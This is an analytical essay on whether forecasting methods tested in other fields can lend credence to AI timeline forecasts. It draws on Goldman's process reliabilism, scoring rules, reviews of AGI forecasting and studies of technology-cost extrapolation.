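# Can Tested Forecasting Methods Stand In for a Track Record in AI Forecasting?

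## What does it mean to trust a forecast for its method?

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence systems will reach particular abilities and what will follow. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around these estimates. Some can be checked within months. Others concern events that have never happened, so nobody has an outcome track record on them, meaning a score on questions whose answers are now known. One response is to look at how the forecaster reached the estimate. If the same method has worked in other fields, that success may lend the forecast some credibility.

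Three examples show how much the wait to check a forecast can vary. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey taken that April and May, AI experts forecast a result on a benchmark, or standard test. They estimated the length, in hours of work for a human expert, of the longest software task that any AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, the organisation that runs the test, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

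The same experts forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median forecast date was 2050.

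People in the field call the chance that AI wipes out humanity p(doom). *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay hostile to the whole practice of making such estimates, lists published figures ranging from 95–100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to zero for the investor Marc Andreessen. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is around 10–20%.

### How forecasters earn a score

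A forecast resolves when the event or deadline arrives and people can check the answer. Once enough of a person's forecasts have resolved, we can measure their calibration and Brier score. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

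| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will any model pass a certain coding test by June? | 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| Will a certain company release a new model by July? | 0.6 | Yes (1) | 0.16 |
| Will a certain AI bill become law this year? | 0.3 | No (0) | 0.09 |

The gaps average 0.087, much better than the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 50% to everything. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, reports almost the same score, 0.086 after adjusting for question difficulty, for superforecasters, people chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. But three questions are far too few to tell skill from luck. If the bill had passed, the third gap would have been 0.49 and the average 0.22, barely better than answering 50% throughout.

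Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and announces *f*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which equals (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on *f*, and it is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so the forecaster expects the lowest, and therefore best, score by announcing *p*. Without squaring, the score can reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 70% would expect an average error of 0.42 by announcing 70%, but only 0.30 by announcing 100%.

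Calibration alone can make a forecaster look better than they are. If half the events on a list come true, someone who gives each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't indicated which ones to expect. The Brier score penalizes this, giving those forecasts 0.25, where 0 is perfect.

None of these tools can do much to test a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Multiplying the panel's medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though only roughly, since medians don't strictly multiply. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, that won't refute the forecast, because the panel gave that result a 60% chance. Arrival in 2035 wouldn't refute it either, because the panel also gave early arrival a fair chance. Either way, there will be only one outcome to check, and it may be decades away. Bold forecasts are easier to refute, since someone who is sure of AGI by 2030 will be clearly wrong if it hasn't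 arrived by then.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. If it hasn't happened by 2100, a forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who said 10% gets 0.01. Both would be excellent averages over many questions, even though the two forecasts differ tenfold. Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors are only slightly easier to judge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If no such catastrophe happens by then, the outcome will be consistent with either figure.

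Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, conclude that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Tetlock ran the research that made superforecasters famous, so the concession carries some weight. The Cosmos Institute essay goes further, arguing that calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole run of estimates and never of a single one. A superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is meaningful because roughly 17% of the many other events given that figure happened. An extinction estimate has no similar set of forecasts behind it, so the essay concludes that it gives us no information about the world. The essay seems right about calibration, but its conclusion is premature because it assumes that only a run of similar forecasts by the same person could support a number.

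### What reviewers of AGI forecasting have found

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, is the most thorough recent review of the field. The researchers say that it is not a systematic review and that language models wrote most of the draft, which the researchers then checked and revised. They find no resolved AGI forecasts by which to judge forecasters, and little independent validation of the forecasting models that shape expectations. Single teams or individuals typically built these models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. The best-known model did receive serious written criticism, but this falls well short of the scrutiny that competing research groups provide in weather forecasting.

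Sarma and colleagues then rate the signals that people cite about AGI's arrival. They rate growth in training computing power, capital investment, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates as "High". They rate the continuation of scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, as "Medium". Specific timeline predictions and forecasts of economic impact are rated "Low".

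These ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate it is. A date such as 2035 is rated "Low" because nobody has a track record with such dates and they vary widely with the assumptions, not because anyone checked a batch of them and found them inaccurate. The shift towards earlier dates is rated "High", but the new dates could still be wrong. The reviewers warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

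An older study, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), did include some failed forecasts. It used a database of predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single year, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Thirty-four of the 95 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, and the 15 whose dates had already passed had clustered in much the same way. One would expect people with no feedback to learn from to keep predicting human-level AI in about twenty years, decade after decade.

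The study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. The column used for the comparison apparently recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", one of eight labels for how the predictor had reached it. As a result, some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and attributed it to a miscommunication about what the data meant.

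When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by group, he found differences. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers. The data are very sparse, and they concern which dates people chose, not who was right. Ten years after the correction, Sarma and colleagues still repeat the original claim about experts. That claim no longer holds, though the error does not affect the findings that predictions varied widely and that past ones failed.

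### Three methods with records elsewhere

Armstrong and Sotala observed that experts tend to judge well when feedback is quick and a problem can be split into parts. They suggested that AI forecasters could move closer to these conditions by breaking up the question, building explicit models or practising on related tasks with known answers. Forecasters in other fields have long used three methods of this kind, and each now has a prominent use in AI forecasting.

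Trend extrapolation assumes that a quantity will keep changing at its past rate. The usual example is METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task can be, in skilled-human working time, for an AI system to complete it with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and one model reached nearly five hours in December 2025. If doublings continue to take seven months, three more would bring it to about forty hours, a working week, around September 2027. Sarma and colleagues forecast that AI systems will reach week-long projects in the late 2020s if the long-run trend continues, or in late 2026 or early 2027 if a recent acceleration continues.

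Another approach starts with a reference class, a set of past cases treated as similar to the one in question, and uses their outcomes to make a starting estimate. In American manufacturing, for example, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Economists who treat AI as the same general kind of technology expect a long delay between capable systems and a transformed economy, and some put the transformation in the 2040s or later. The main difficulty is deciding whether AI belongs in the same reference class as electricity.

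Decomposition splits a question into parts, estimates each, and combines the estimates by a rule. The most influential example in AI forecasting is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, written in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. In outline, it estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need, using the human brain as a guide, and when developers will have that much. Its median estimate was around 2050. Tom Davidson's later model uses different parts, including how readily AI can replace human researchers and how fast hardware gets cheaper. Several parts of both models are extrapolated trends, so decomposition and trend extrapolation overlap in practice.

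### The person, the method and the argument

A listener who accepts one of these forecasts might be trusting the person who made it, the method that person used, or the particular argument. There is reason to trust one of these but not another more often than people might think.

A track record of outcomes normally supports trust in the people who made the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives an example. The forecasters in its earlier survey had been about right on AI benchmarks for 2025. Their median forecast for a hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The same forecasters gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. The organisers used the word "naively" for trusting that date because the benchmark forecasts had been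 accurate.

Forecasters with different credentials can also disagree. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. Someone who trusts a forecast because of who made it still has to decide whether subject knowledge or forecasting skill counts for more, and the RAND reviewers found no empirical basis for weighting the two.

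Many people can use the same method on many questions, so a method can build up a record that no single forecaster has. But somebody has to supply inputs and make choices before a method produces a date, and those inputs and choices make up the argument for that date. Biological Anchors gave about 2050 with its original inputs, while later analysts who used newer trend data in similar models got about 2030.

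An argument that uses a sound method can also fail at a later step. Armstrong and Sotala describe a common type of prediction in which human-level AI arrives once computers match the brain on some measure, such as operations per second. The extrapolation of computing power may be excellent, but the conclusion also depends on the premise that no new ideas are required, which they found predictors often left out. In their analysis, Kurzweil's forecast of the "Singularity" mixes a broad class of evolutionary and technological changes, a causal model and Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. They remark that the main evidence for the accuracy of the resulting law is Kurzweil's own expertise.

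The proposal under examination puts the weight on the method. It borrows from process reliabilism, the view, associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Informal versions are already in circulation: Sarma and colleagues count it among the strengths of extrapolating AI trends that similar extrapolation did reasonably well in neighbouring fields, with Moore's law as their example. A tested method, here, is a stated procedure whose accuracy researchers have measured against known outcomes in at least one field. To say that a forecast "deserves credence" is to say that a listener should give it more weight than the same number offered as a guess, even though the forecaster has no outcome track record on the question. The argument then runs:

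1. The method is accurate in the fields where researchers have tested it.
2. The forecaster used this method to reach this forecast about AI.
3. Therefore, this forecast about AI deserves credence.

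## What does process reliabilism demand of a forecasting method?

Goldman (1979), in *What is Justified Belief?*, gave process reliabilism its standard form. He wanted to explain, without evaluative terms such as "good grounds", why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified. He noticed that wishful thinking, hunches, hasty generalisation and confused reasoning often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. So he proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it.

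Process reliabilism judges a belief by what actually caused it, so having a good argument available is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who justifiably believes two things that together imply a third. If he believes the third only because he hopes it is true, that belief is not justified, even though he could have inferred it from the other two. Likewise, an analyst who feels that AGI will arrive in 2035, and then looks for a trend line that reaches the right level in 2035, has not used trend extrapolation in the sense the theory requires. The published forecast would look the same either way, so a reader may be unable to tell which process produced it.

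Goldman accepted that a reliable process sometimes produces errors, so some justified beliefs are false. He thought the ordinary idea of justification was too vague to set an exact threshold for how reliable a process must be. He also treated justification as a matter of degree. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing it is there than someone who glimpsed it from a great distance, because beliefs based on a close look are true more often. This suits forecasting, where the claim at issue is only that a forecast from a tested method deserves more weight than a guess.

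### Goldman's two clauses

Reasoning needed separate treatment. Even excellent reasoning can produce false conclusions from false premises, and it would be odd to call the reasoning unreliable for that. Goldman therefore required only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that a sufficient share of its conclusions are true when its starting beliefs are true. The core of the theory is then a pair of clauses:

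- **Base clause.** A belief is justified if it results directly from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs. Seeing that there is a dog outside is the usual sort of example.
- **Inference clause.** A belief is justified if it results directly from a conditionally reliable process that does start from other beliefs, and those starting beliefs are themselves justified.

The inference clause can apply repeatedly, with the conclusion of one inference serving as a starting belief for the next. If any step is bad, every belief that depends on it is unjustified, however good the later reasoning. Goldman therefore called the view "Historical Reliabilism."

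### What "reliable" means for a forecast

"Reliable" has two readings. On the frequency reading, a process's reliability is the share of its beliefs that are true over the long run of its actual use. On the propensity reading, it is the share that would be true across a range of possible uses, including some that never happen. Goldman left the choice open in 1979 because people normally assume that the two figures are about the same.

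The two readings give different results for AGI forecasts. Since AGI has not arrived, no method of dating it has any successes to count on the frequency reading. Alston, in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, gives a good reason to prefer the propensity reading anyway. An instrument can be highly reliable even if nobody ever uses it, and a bad instrument used only once may give the right reading by luck. Alston asks instead whether the process would yield mostly true beliefs over a long and varied run of cases, in the kind of circumstances people typically encounter.

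That helps the AGI forecaster somewhat, because a method can be reliable for a question on which it has no results. But nobody can observe a propensity directly, so past results are still the main evidence for it, and the arrival of AGI is not a typical circumstance. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, describes reliability as a high ratio of true to false beliefs across some relevant set of situations, and notes that reliabilists disagree about which situations belong in the set. Whether a borrowed forecasting method counts as reliable for the AI question therefore depends largely on whether that question belongs in the same set as the ones on which researchers tested the method.

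The theory needs another adjustment because forecasters mostly deal in probabilities, and a forecast of 80% is not simply true or false. *What is justified credence?*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, discusses how to extend the theory to credences, or degrees of confidence. The philosopher Jeff Dunn proposes that a process for forming credences is reliable if it is well calibrated.

Calibration alone is too weak a test, as the post shows with an example. An urn holds 100 numbered balls, half of them white. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white, but considers only the number and says there is a 50% chance that ball 73 is white. A person who always did this would be almost perfectly calibrated, yet the credence is plainly unjustified. Following the philosopher Weng Hong Tang, the post therefore also requires that the person have no fuller body of evidence that would support a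 different probability.

This condition is hard to meet for anyone who borrows a method. Suppose an economist has current figures for how quickly firms are adopting AI, but estimates how fast AI will raise productivity using only the history of electricity. The historical method might be well calibrated across many technologies. But if the adoption figures point to a different probability, the estimate has the same fault as the one about ball 73.

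### A sound method with bad inputs

Trend extrapolation, reasoning from reference classes and decomposition all start from other beliefs, so the inference clause applies to them. Testing a method can show that it is conditionally reliable, but not that a particular forecaster had good reason to believe the inputs.

The inputs to trend extrapolation are the past data and the belief that every point in the series measures the same thing. A reference-class forecast needs accurate records of the past cases and a justified belief that the new case resembles them. The inputs to a decomposition are its component estimates, so a model such as Biological Anchors needs a defensible figure for how much computing power human-level AI would require. Decomposition doesn't supply that figure, however often it has succeeded elsewhere.

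In an invented example, a forecaster finds a chart of the longest software task that AI systems can complete. The length doubles steadily every six months, from 15 minutes in January 2024 to 4 hours in January 2026. She wants to know when AI will manage a 32-hour task. That is three doublings beyond 4 hours, so she extends the line and forecasts July 2027. Suppose that extending such a line by 18 months has worked well in other fields, and that she does it correctly.

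However, the chart came from an anonymous post that gave no source for its numbers, and she never checked. The chart's maker had added easier tasks at each update. On a fixed set of tasks, the length had doubled only once a year, reaching 1 hour in January 2026. From there, 32 hours is five doublings away, so the same method gives January 2031, three and a half years later than her forecast from the bad data.

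Under the inference clause, her forecast of July 2027 is unjustified because she had no good reason to trust the chart, and it would be unjustified even if the chart had happened to be accurate. If a careful organisation had published the figures with an error that nobody could reasonably have spotted, her forecast could have been justified but wrong.

Goldman admits the appeal of a more generous view, which he calls "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism" because it looks only at the last stage of the process. He grants that a person who reasons soundly from beliefs, some of them unjustified, has in one sense done as well as anyone could expect from that starting point. This view may be a fair way to judge a forecaster's skill at extrapolating, but a listener who wants to know when AI will complete 32-hour tasks needs the earlier stages to be sound as well.

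A forecaster can partly choose what counts as method and what counts as input, and her choice affects what a test can establish. She could list "this trend will continue" among her starting beliefs. The method is then only arithmetic, which is conditionally reliable in every field, and all the doubt is about her unsupported belief about the future. If continuing the trend is instead part of the method, the method's conditional reliability depends on how often such trends continue, given accurate past data. A test in another field can measure that. It would be cheating to use the first description when claiming that the method is reliable and the second when listing the inputs.

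Test results can also reflect the quality of a method's inputs as well as the quality of the method itself. Hatfield (1986), in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, makes a related point about the mind's tendency to search memory for information that fits a new belief. This tendency promotes accuracy if the stored beliefs are mostly true and error if they are mostly false. Hatfield doubts that it has any fixed reliability of its own.

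Suppose a forecasting method is right 85% of the time with sound inputs and 20% of the time with unsound ones. In a source field with good official statistics, where 95% of the inputs are sound, it will be right about 82% of the time. In a target field where only 60% are sound, it will be right 59% of the time. Quoting the 82% figure for the target field would overstate the method's accuracy there, even though the method had not changed.

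A separate problem, which Goldman mentions in a footnote, is that a long chain of inference can be very unreliable even when each step is reliable enough to pass. If a decomposition needs six estimates, each with an independent 90% chance of being close enough, there is about a 53% chance that all six will be. Yet the result would count as justified if the two clauses were applied one step at a time. Goldman replies that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about this problem, and that a theory with other aims could use stricter principles. Assessing a forecast requires stricter principles, with a test of the combined answer as well as the separate steps.

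### Basic processes and learned methods

Goldman's 1979 paper is mostly about what minds do naturally, such as seeing, remembering and drawing simple inferences. Fitting an exponential curve, by contrast, has to be learned. In his book *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman separated basic psychological processes from learned methods, which Alston understands as roughly the difference between native and acquired abilities. A belief reached through a learned method is fully justified only if both the method and the underlying mental processes are good enough.

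It also matters how the person came to have the method. According to *Reliabilism*, Mattey's lecture notes on a 1988 paper by Goldman, the person must have acquired it through other methods or processes that are either reliable or "meta-reliable", meaning that they tend to produce reliable methods. An objection by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows why some such rule is needed. Suppose someone consults tea leaves at exactly 2:17 one Friday afternoon to learn how many planets there are. If that exact procedure happens only once and gives the right answer, its success rate is 100%. Goldman doubts that anyone uses a method so narrowly defined, and adds that even if someone did, they could not have acquired it in a suitable way.

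A forecaster who adopts extrapolation because it scored well in other fields is in a much better position than the tea-leaf reader, since they chose their method by looking at outcomes. Within the fields where the method was tested, this seems to be how Goldman wanted people to acquire their methods.

It is less clear whether success elsewhere is enough in the target field. The forecaster is following a rule something like "use whatever has worked elsewhere", and by Goldman's standard that rule has to be meta-reliable too. Hatfield likewise says that learned methods in general need two tests, one of the method and one of whatever selects it, both over a wide range of circumstances. For forecasting, this would mean choosing methods by their scores in some fields and then checking their scores in others. If the chosen methods also did well in those other fields, that would directly support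 borrowing methods for a new field. Without such a study, the rule is sensible, but its success rate is unknown.

The rule can also fail because of how people apply it. Suppose a forecaster tries ten methods with good records and adopts the one that puts AGI in 2030 because they already believed that date. They have chosen the method for its answer rather than its record. Even if each of the ten methods is respectable on its own, picking the one that gives a favoured answer has no tendency to produce true answers.

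Goldman has a separate category for people who use bad methods through no fault of their own. His example is a member of a pre-scientific culture who makes predictions by an approved method such as astrology, with no training in statistics or experiment and no reliable way to discover that the method fails. Goldman calls this person's belief "weakly" justified, meaning that the believer is blameless even though the belief is badly formed. A junior analyst who inherits an untested AGI model from respected colleagues might have a similar excuse, but a weaker one, because analysts can often test a model by hindcasting, which means giving it only the data from before some past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. Either way, knowing that the analyst was blameless does little to help a listener decide whether to rely on the forecast.

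Even a good method, acquired in a good way, can fail to justify a belief if the person ignores evidence against it. In Goldman's 1979 example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and that the memories are not real. Jones ignores the warning and goes on believing his memories. Goldman concludes that his beliefs are unjustified, despite coming from a reliable process, because Jones had evidence that he could and should have used.

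He limits this duty to steps like recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies, so a forecaster need not run every imaginable check. But a forecaster who has read that a benchmark's questions leaked into the training data, and extrapolates the scores anyway, is in Jones's position, even if the report later proves false.

### Approved lists

Approved-list reliabilism adds an explicit way for credit to pass from one use of a method to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this version of the theory, which Goldman developed in 1992, describes how people decide whether to call a belief justified. They first use observation and inference to judge the track records of different processes, form opinions about which are reliable, and build up mental lists of approved and disapproved processes. They then count a particular belief as justified if the process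 behind it is on the approved list or strongly resembles one that is. The 1979 paper already contained a version of this idea, which allowed for processes "very similar" to the accepted ones.

An informed person's list of approved methods might well include extrapolating the number of transistors on a chip, since Moore's law held for decades. Extrapolating METR's time horizon has no equally long record, so if it belongs on the list, it borrows its credibility from the older practice by resembling it.

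This support is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the theory explains why people *call* beliefs justified, but doesn't show that they are right to. Goldman said explicitly in 1979 that the explanation appeals to what people believe about a process's reliability, which may be mistaken. So the theory can explain why an audience agrees when a forecaster mentions Moore's law, but someone still has to show that the resemblance preserves accuracy before we can conclude that the AI forecast is likely to be accurate. Second, the encyclopedia describes one version of the theory in which "this belief is justified" is true whenever the process is on the speaker's own list. An engineer who had seen many trends hold and an economist who had seen many break could then disagree about whether a forecast is justified and both be right, which would be little use to someone trying to decide between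 them.

The other is that a process can resemble items on both lists. Extending the trend in METR's results to predict when AI will do a month's work is like extrapolating transistor counts, but it is also like the predictions Armstrong and Sotala criticised, which dated human-level AI by when computers would match the brain. People will tend to notice whichever likeness supports their existing view of the forecast.

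A method's apparent reliability also depends on how broadly one describes it. "Extrapolating a trend" covers thousands of cases with very mixed results, whereas "extrapolating the time horizon from 2026 to AGI" covers one case, which has no result. Goldman conceded that he had no precise rule for choosing the right level of description. We need evidence about forecasts to learn which similarities keep a method accurate when it moves to a new field, because the theory of approved lists cannot settle that.

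### Norman and his listeners

A reliable method is of limited use to people who have no reason to think it reliable. The philosopher Laurence BonJour gave the best-known illustration in 1980, as an objection to theories like Goldman's. In his example, a man named Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day the power makes him believe that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying image or experience. The simple theory implies that this belief is justified because it comes from a reliable process, but BonJour thinks it obviously isn't.

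Reliabilists have several replies. An approved-list theorist would say that we react as we do because Norman's power resembles extrasensory perception, which is on most people's disapproved list. Jack Lyons, another reliabilist, would add the condition that a belief that doesn't come from inference must come from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints. Norman's power seems to fail this condition, because the story suggests that it appeared out of nowhere. Lyons's reply doesn't carry over to forecasting methods, because they are inferences. Whichever reply is best, the case distinguishes whether a method is reliable from whether anyone has reason to believe that it is.

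An untested AI forecasting model could be in Norman's situation. Perhaps one of the existing models would give accurate dates for AGI across a wide range of possible histories. Under the simple theory, its builder's forecast may already be justified if the inputs are good. But a minister or an investor who hears the forecast can't tell this model from a dozen others that sound equally plausible and give different dates.

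Alston describes a similar character, Sam, who has firm convictions about the current weather around the world, such as that it is 66 degrees Fahrenheit and raining in Bombay. Sam has no idea where these convictions come from, but they are almost always correct, and over time this convinces onlookers that it can't be luck. Alston holds that Sam knows what the weather is but isn't justified in his beliefs about it, because he has no grounds for them. The onlookers could reasonably rely on Sam's beliefs because they have seen his record, whereas nobody in BonJour's story has such a record for Norman.

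Reliabilists acknowledge that their theory does not supply this kind of evidence. Beddor notes that people usually can't discover by reflection alone whether a process is reliable, since that depends on what the world is like. Vision, for example, would be unreliable in a world full of mirages. In *The Internalist Conception of Justification* (1980), Goldman said that his theory is a way to assess beliefs people already hold and contains no instructions for someone still deciding what to believe. On that account, it can't guide someone deciding whether to accept an AGI forecast.

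In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman imagined a novice who hears two experts disagree and lacks the knowledge to judge between them directly. The novice can consider how well each expert argues, whether other experts agree, what credentials each has, whether either has an interest or bias, and how often each has been right before. Goldman thought track records might well be the novice's best evidence. He was wary of simply counting how many experts hold a view, because experts who follow one another's opinions add little to the first one's. That worry applies to AGI forecasting because, as the RAND reviewers warned, forecasters and companies move in the same circles.

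Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes check an expert's record, even without the expertise to judge the expert's claims when they are made. His example is an eclipse. Few people can assess an astronomer's calculation that the sun will go dark over a certain town many years from now, but on the day itself anyone in the town can see whether it does.

We don't yet know the answers to forecasting questions about AGI, but people have used the same methods, such as extrapolating trends, consulting past cases and breaking up questions, in fields where the answers are now known. Those results can give a listener reason to trust an AGI forecaster who has never had a forecast about AGI resolve. But they are still outcome records, built up from resolved forecasts. Under process reliabilism, the listener needs a record for the method rather than the person, and without one knows no more about the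 AGI forecaster than about Norman.

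## How accurate is trend extrapolation, and does its use in AI match what was tested?

Trend extrapolation has a track record, mostly in studies of technology costs. Many of these costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. On a chart with a logarithmic cost axis, every 10% fall covers the same distance, so these costs follow a roughly straight line that a forecaster can extend.

Real costs wander around any line, and the forecaster has to decide what the wandering means. One option is to treat the line as fixed and expect the cost to return to it after an unusual year. The other is to assume that an unusual year has a permanent effect, which statisticians call a random walk with drift. If *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, then

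*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

where *μ*, the drift, is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is that year's random shock. To make a forecast, one estimates *μ* from past data, starts from the latest cost, and adds *μ* once for each year ahead. Suppose a component cost $100 five years ago and costs $59 now. That is a fall of about 10% a year, so the forecast for five years from now is $35. Only the first and last costs affect this number. The costs in between show how large the yearly shocks tend to be, and therefore how far the forecast might miss.

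### Tests on technology costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) made the first statistically rigorous comparison of extrapolation rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected costs for 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware, with 10 to 39 years of data for each, and tested six rules by using earlier data to forecast later costs. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which cost falls as the total number of units ever produced rises. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially with time, was close behind.

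The two rules did about equally well because production tends to grow exponentially, so time and total production rise together. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one rule forecast too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Using one rule to check the other therefore adds little information.

Another of the six rules, which combined time and production, fitted the past well, but its forecasts for later years had such large and erratic errors that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They took this as a sign of overfitting, where a flexible curve fits chance variation in the data. They also found that differences in predictability between technologies were about ten times as large as those between rules, with beer and aluminium among the easiest to forecast.

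Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random walk with drift and worked out how large its errors should be. They used 53 technologies and based each forecast on only the five latest yearly changes in cost. This gave them 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. In their formula, a forecast *t* years ahead from *m* past changes has an expected squared error, measured in logarithms, proportional to

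*t* + *t*²/*m*

The first term comes from the shocks still to come, which add up year by year. The second comes from misjudging the drift. A small mistake in the yearly rate becomes *t* times as large after *t* years, so its square grows with *t*², and having more past data makes the mistake smaller. With five past changes, the formula gives these results:

| Years ahead | *t* + *t*²/5 | Typical error, relative to one year ahead |
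|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 20 | 100 | 9.1 |

Forecasting five years ahead instead of one multiplies the squared error by about 8 and the typical error, its square root, by about 3. Suppose the yearly shocks, estimated from the five changes, are about 10%. The full formula also multiplies the squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 here, because the forecaster has to estimate the size of the shocks. The typical error is then about 17% one year ahead and 56% five years ahead.

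Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that tend to persist from year to year. They corrected for this persistence with one extra parameter, tuned on the same forecasts, so the close match after the correction is weaker evidence than the match in how errors grew.

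The choice of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept those whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole period, which a forecaster partway through could not have known. The 13 they left out included nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. There may be a similar selection in AI, where people pay most attention to the series that have risen steadily.

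*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) tested extrapolation against expert judgment for six energy technologies, comparing forecasts from various past years with the costs observed in 2019. Extrapolation's central estimates were closer overall, and its ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. But both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, probably because government policies and market changes had transformed the whole energy sector. The researchers acknowledge in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they studied one period and a group of related technologies. Because the misses probably had a shared cause, they are closer to one failure than to six independent ones.

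### Why forecasters often weaken a trend

Outside technology, the best evidence comes from the Makridakis competitions, which test how well forecasting methods predict the withheld final stretch of many real time series. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, used the 1,001 series from an early competition to test a damped trend, which shrinks the expected change at each step. With a damping factor of 0.9, the forecast adds 90% of the latest trend at the first step, 81% at the second and 73% at the third. Damping was more accurate than continuing the trend in a straight line, particularly for forecasts far ahead.

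Later tests mostly gave the same result. In the M3 competition, published in 2000, the Theta method beat the damped trend, but it also weakened the trend. It turned out to be equivalent to a simple smoothing method that adds only half the slope of a fitted straight line.

Damping would make a large difference to a long AI forecast. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every seven months, and a forecaster damps the trend so that each seven-month period has 0.9 times as many doublings as the one before. Over seven years, the undamped trend gives 12 doublings, or growth of about 4,100 times. The damped trend gives about 6.5 doublings, or growth of about 90 times, and would never exceed nine doublings however far it was extended.

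The technology studies don't settle whether AI forecasters should damp trends. Farmer and Lafond found some sign that progress more than about 11 years ahead was slower than extrapolation predicted, which favours damping, but they had little data at that distance. In the energy study, progress was faster than predicted, so damping would have made the errors worse.

### METR's time horizon

Most AI benchmarks are poorly suited to extrapolation because their scores cannot rise above 100%. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that we cannot forecast the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2035 when nobody has yet built tests hard enough for them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by measuring task difficulty in human working time, which has no upper limit.

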